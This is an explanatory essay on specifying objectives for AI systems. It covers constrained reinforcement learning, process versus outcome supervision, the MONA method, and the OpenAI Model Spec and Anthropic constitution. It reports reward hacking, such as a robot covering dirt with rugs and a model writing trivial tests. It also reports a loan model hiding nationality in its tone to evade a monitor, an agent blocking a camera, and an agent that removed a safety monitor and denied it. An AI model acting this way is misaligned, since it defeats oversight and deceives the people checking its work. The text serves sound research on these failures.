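The taxi company that wanted the fastest trips for at most 10 units of energy on average had a goal that broke one of the axioms behind ordinary reward functions. Constrained reinforcement learning can state that goal directly. Besides the reward, the designer defines a cost and sets a limit d on it. Training then has to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost. A common way to solve this is to combine both parts in one formula, the Lagrangian:

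L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training improves the policy using the current λ, then raises λ if the average cost is above the limit or lowers it if the average cost is below the limit, but never below zero. It repeats these steps until the policy stabilizes.

Route X took 20 minutes and 10 units of energy, and route Y took 15 minutes and 11 units. With a penalty of λ minutes per unit, X totals 20 + 10λ and Y totals 15 + 11λ, so Y has the lower total until λ reaches 5. If λ starts at 0, the taxis take Y and use too much energy. Training keeps raising λ, and the taxis switch to X once it passes 5. If the designer had fixed λ at 4, the taxis would always have broken the energy limit.

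Osei applied a fixed penalty to the simulated robot that had learned to cover dirt with rugs. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one is a disposal bin, and it can carry one unit of dirt at a time. A cheap sensor counts the squares that look clean, so the score starts at 20 and cannot exceed 24. The intended objective is the number of units that reach the bin. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 layouts. The policy that covered the dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0, nearly the same as the 23.9 for the policy that took it to the bin.

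Osei then trained one robot on the sensor score alone and another with a penalty. The second robot incurred a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Each unit of cost took 2 points off its reward. The final policies did as follows:

| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Rugs placed | 2 | 0 |
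| Units delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the unpenalised robot's level, so the demonstrations were responsible for much of the improvement.

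Osei also proves that every run in this grid satisfies

rise in sensor score = units delivered + total cost

because every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or still on board the robot. The penalised robot's score rose by 3, with 2 deliveries and a cost of 1. It placed no rugs, so it must have ended the run carrying dirt, although Osei writes that the policy was free of this behaviour. (For the other robot, Osei lists a rise of 2, which does not fit a final score of 23.)

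The equation guarantees that if the program keeps the cost at or below a cap K, the deliveries can fall short of the rise in the sensor score by at most K. Osei has not yet tested a hard cap.

But the equation also shows how favourable this test was. Deliveries equal the rise in the score minus the cost, so anyone who can calculate the cost could have rewarded deliveries instead. Osei wrote the penalty to target the only two tricks the grid allows. A real robot could push dirt under the sofa, which a limit on rugs would not cover. A constraint removes only the exploits its author thought of, whereas inverse reward design at least treats the designer's list as incomplete, and a penalty for departing from a base policy needs no list. A constraint is still worth having for an act as serious as injuring the cat, provided that the robot can detect it.

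### Scoring the steps

Limits work for actions that a designer can name in advance. But a language model's reasoning can go wrong in too many ways to list, so researchers have tried judging each step individually.

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 4 eggs break, leaving 32. A solution could also reach 32 by miscalculating 3 times 12 as 34 and then subtracting 2 instead of 4. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so it rewards this solution despite both mistakes. Process supervision labels each step, so it marks both steps as wrong. This is close to the difference between scoring outcomes and scoring actions.

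In an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that outcome feedback was enough to keep wrong answers rare and needed less labelling, but that process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped keep wrong steps rare. The steps may matter as much as the answer in education, for example. The paper recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback in most other cases.

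The following year, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small language model, then trained reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: a large model's judgment of each step, the large model's judgment of the whole solution, and a check of whether the final answer was correct. Reward models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, and those trained on whole-solution judgments did better than those trained on final-answer checks.

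Lightman and colleagues were not certain which of the two outcome methods was the fairer comparison. Final-answer checks accept solutions like the one about the eggs, and they thought their mathematics problems exaggerated this weakness. The large model's verdicts could reject such solutions, but step labels still did better, so some of the advantage probably came from showing where a solution went wrong. With step scores, the researchers' system solved 78.2% of problems in a test of competition-level mathematics, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025). Reinforcement learning has since produced models that perform far better, often by rewarding only the final answer, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

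Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions. Training a model to produce high-scoring steps puts much more pressure on the grader, which is itself a learned model with errors. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better. If the grader has learned that correct steps often begin by restating the problem, training can fill solutions with restatements.

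Better graders are expensive because people have to label many steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this expense by training a grader to write out its reasoning before predicting whether a solution is correct. The grader's reward depends only on that prediction. A grader that checks the steps accurately in its reasoning should predict better, so the reward should also strengthen step checking. This argument assumes that the correctness of the steps determines the outcome, but the egg solution is a counterexample.

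A program can also check a model's steps without being trained. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation that a model may use has a specified type of input and output, and a program checks that every step matches those types. Persuasive wording cannot change the result. But the check can pass a step that is wrong for the problem. For example, adding two numbers instead of multiplying them still produces a number.

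Step scores therefore remove one error, the rewarding of answers that are right by luck, but they make training depend on someone's judgment of what a good step is. For agents, that judgment can be hard to make, because it may be possible to tell whether an action was right only from its results.

### Approval in place of results

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with rewards that arrive later. This is how the cleaning robot learns to cross clean squares to reach a dirty rug, and also how it learns to tip out its bin. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this kind of plan multi-step reward hacking, because it earns reward only if several steps work together. Scoring each step does not prevent it if training still adds up the scores.

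The Google DeepMind researchers' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), instead trains each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. Later rewards do not count towards the action, as if the discount factor γ were 0.

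An overseer would approve of a move towards the dirty rug, so the robot can still learn to cross clean squares. Tipping out the bin collects no dirt at that moment, and an overseer who sees no use in it does not approve. The robot then has no incentive to learn the trick, even if nobody would have noticed it. Unlike the potential-based hints of Ng and colleagues, approval is meant to change which policy is best, by favouring plans that the overseer understands.

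Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback for each step. In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points for valid, correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so bad code could easily pass. MONA scored lower on the training reward but clearly higher on better tests the researchers had withheld.

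This comparison was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and then used training to improve it. They acknowledge that this instruction affected what the model explored.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision always matched nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model rarely triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality.

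It had learned to pass the information on through its tone. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the summary described as a healthy ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the new summary described her as having "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities this way greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but did not affect the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

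The monitor seems to have mattered less than this suggests. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that training can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the code.

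The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and the run ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which scores higher if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even when the approval was very inaccurate, the researchers could find a planning distance that let the agent do the task without learning to block the camera.

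MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the researchers also tried calculating approval by having a frozen model finish the job and scoring its decision. The summaries soon conveyed nationality through their tone again, because the frozen model responded to it. Many automatic methods for scoring steps similarly use eventual results, so they would undo that protection.

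MONA also lowers performance, because an agent that ignores later rewards will almost by definition earn less reward than an ordinary one. It can miss excellent plans that its overseer does not understand. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol would have been hard or impossible to learn this way, since it surprised the experts who would have had to approve it. Missing such moves has no benefit in Go, where the stated objective is correct. When the objective may be wrong, however, the overseer cannot tell whether a plan it does not understand is brilliant or exploits a mistake in it.

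Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the systems of the time posed too little risk to justify this tradeoff. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that this is no longer true, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the attack.

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the test cases and returned the stored answers. A chatbot can also win approval by telling its overseer what they want to hear. And a model that already has a bad goal from earlier training may pursue it over many steps, even if training with MONA does not reinforce this. MONA moves misspecification from the measure of results to the overseer's judgement of plans, which is an improvement when people can judge a plan better than a suspiciously good result.

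### Firm rules and judgement

An overseer who approves actions one by one needs a standard to apply, and so does a grader. The largest developers have written theirs down, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Both documents contain a few firm rules and a lot of guidance that leaves room for judgement.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping somebody make a bomb. Defaults apply until somebody asks for something else. For example, the model should normally avoid abusing people, but it can make fun of a user who asks for that. Users must explicitly ask to change some defaults, such as objectivity,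 but the model can adjust others, such as its tone, from context.

OpenAI keeps the hard rules few because they restrict people's freedom, but it gives several reasons for not leaving all other decisions to the model's intelligence. A model rarely knows a user's full situation, specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable, and intelligence cannot settle disagreements about values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide which requests to refuse, and the public would have no specific policy to dispute.

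Some written rules became unnecessary as models improved. The Spec once advised models to show their work on hard calculations before giving the answer, but they now learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults. In the new version, OpenAI also warns models against deciding privately what somebody "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email,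 the model can point out that they will likely regret it but should leave the decision to them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly relies on cultivating good judgement rather than on clear rules and decision procedures. Anthropic grants that rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore reserves absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for a few especially dangerous acts. One forbids giving meaningful help with a biological weapons attack (Fortune, 2026). For other decisions, Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional, to whom an employer would not give a rigid checklist.

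OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, so that they can debate what a model should do, while Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude and explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree with them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character, and he thinks the October update widened this difference.

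The difference is one of emphasis. OpenAI's guidance on side effects, for example, is a list of considerations to weigh. The model should avoid irreversible actions and keep its actions proportionate to the task, but also finish the job efficiently. This guidance is meant for cases like the vase in the path of the box-carrying robot. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses every file on it.

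### From a text to a trained model

A model does not follow a document just because its developer has published it. One way to bring the text into training is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in December 2024. It has three main stages:

1. A model receives requests together with the relevant rules, and reasons about the rules before answering.
2. A grader that also has the rules picks out good answers. The researchers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune a model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
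3. In reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the rules scores the model's answers to further requests.

The model therefore learns the rules and is also rewarded based on them. OpenAI says that such techniques help but are "not a complete solution". In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios that covers as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, and that only a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

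When OpenAI updated the Spec in October, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic also uses its constitution to create synthetic training data (examples written by a model). But a model can learn from synthetic documents what its developers want and still follow its grader, as the late o3 checkpoint did in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.

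### Can a written rule be gamed?

Once a developer trains on a written rule, the rule becomes part of the stated objective and can fail like any other part. The wording may not match what its writers meant, as when Astra took "your ability to play chess" to include using a chess engine. A grader may also reward the appearance of compliance. Suppose a rule requires the model to be open about uncertainty, and the grader looks for phrases that express doubt. The model can get the top score by adding the same caveat to every answer, including those it has good reason to be confident in.

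A model can also follow a good rule throughout training and learn the wrong thing from it. If developers always reward it for recommending a doctor, it may learn to care about people's health or to protect itself from blame. Both habits produce the same answers in training, but different ones when a user has already seen three doctors and wants help understanding the diagnosis. OpenAI lists this kind of failure among the reasons its models fall short of the Spec.

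Examples in the text can help rule out wrong interpretations, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Spec because, in them, several considerations support the same answer. Such an example cannot teach a model which consideration should take priority when they conflict. The CoinRun training levels had the same defect, because the coin was always at the far right.

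Anthropic's preference for explained principles may reduce these failures, because a model that has learned a rule's purpose can identify when following the rule would be pointless. But judgement is harder to check than compliance. Two careful readers who agree on whether an answer helped with a biological weapon can still disagree on whether it was wise. Grading for wisdom is therefore more likely to reward the grader's own tastes. Both companies use firm rules for the gravest and most recognisable acts, which makes sense because compliance is easier to check and because those acts are dangerous.

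Defenders of written standards can reply that people can at least read them. OpenAI argues that a public text lets users tell a bug from an intended behaviour and gives critics something definite to correct. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany says that Anthropic's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency and accountability, even though much of it consists of broad principles. He notes that it includes points a company might find uncomfortable to discuss in public, such as that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over users' interests.

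The October update illustrates this advantage. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. The change may make little practical difference, but anyone can see it and object. Reading two reward models side by side would not reveal that one penalized broken vases less than the other.

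This reply is convincing about the stated objective but much less so about the policy. When the developers of MYCIN rewrote a rule, the program applied the new version at the next consultation. OpenAI can rewrite a sentence of the Spec as easily, but it then has to train a model on the new sentence and test whether the model's behaviour has changed. It usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects within about three months, so the text and the model often differ. When a model learns something in training that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI says it adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Adjusting the Spec is reasonable if the rule was mistaken, but otherwise it only makes the stated objective match what the model already does.
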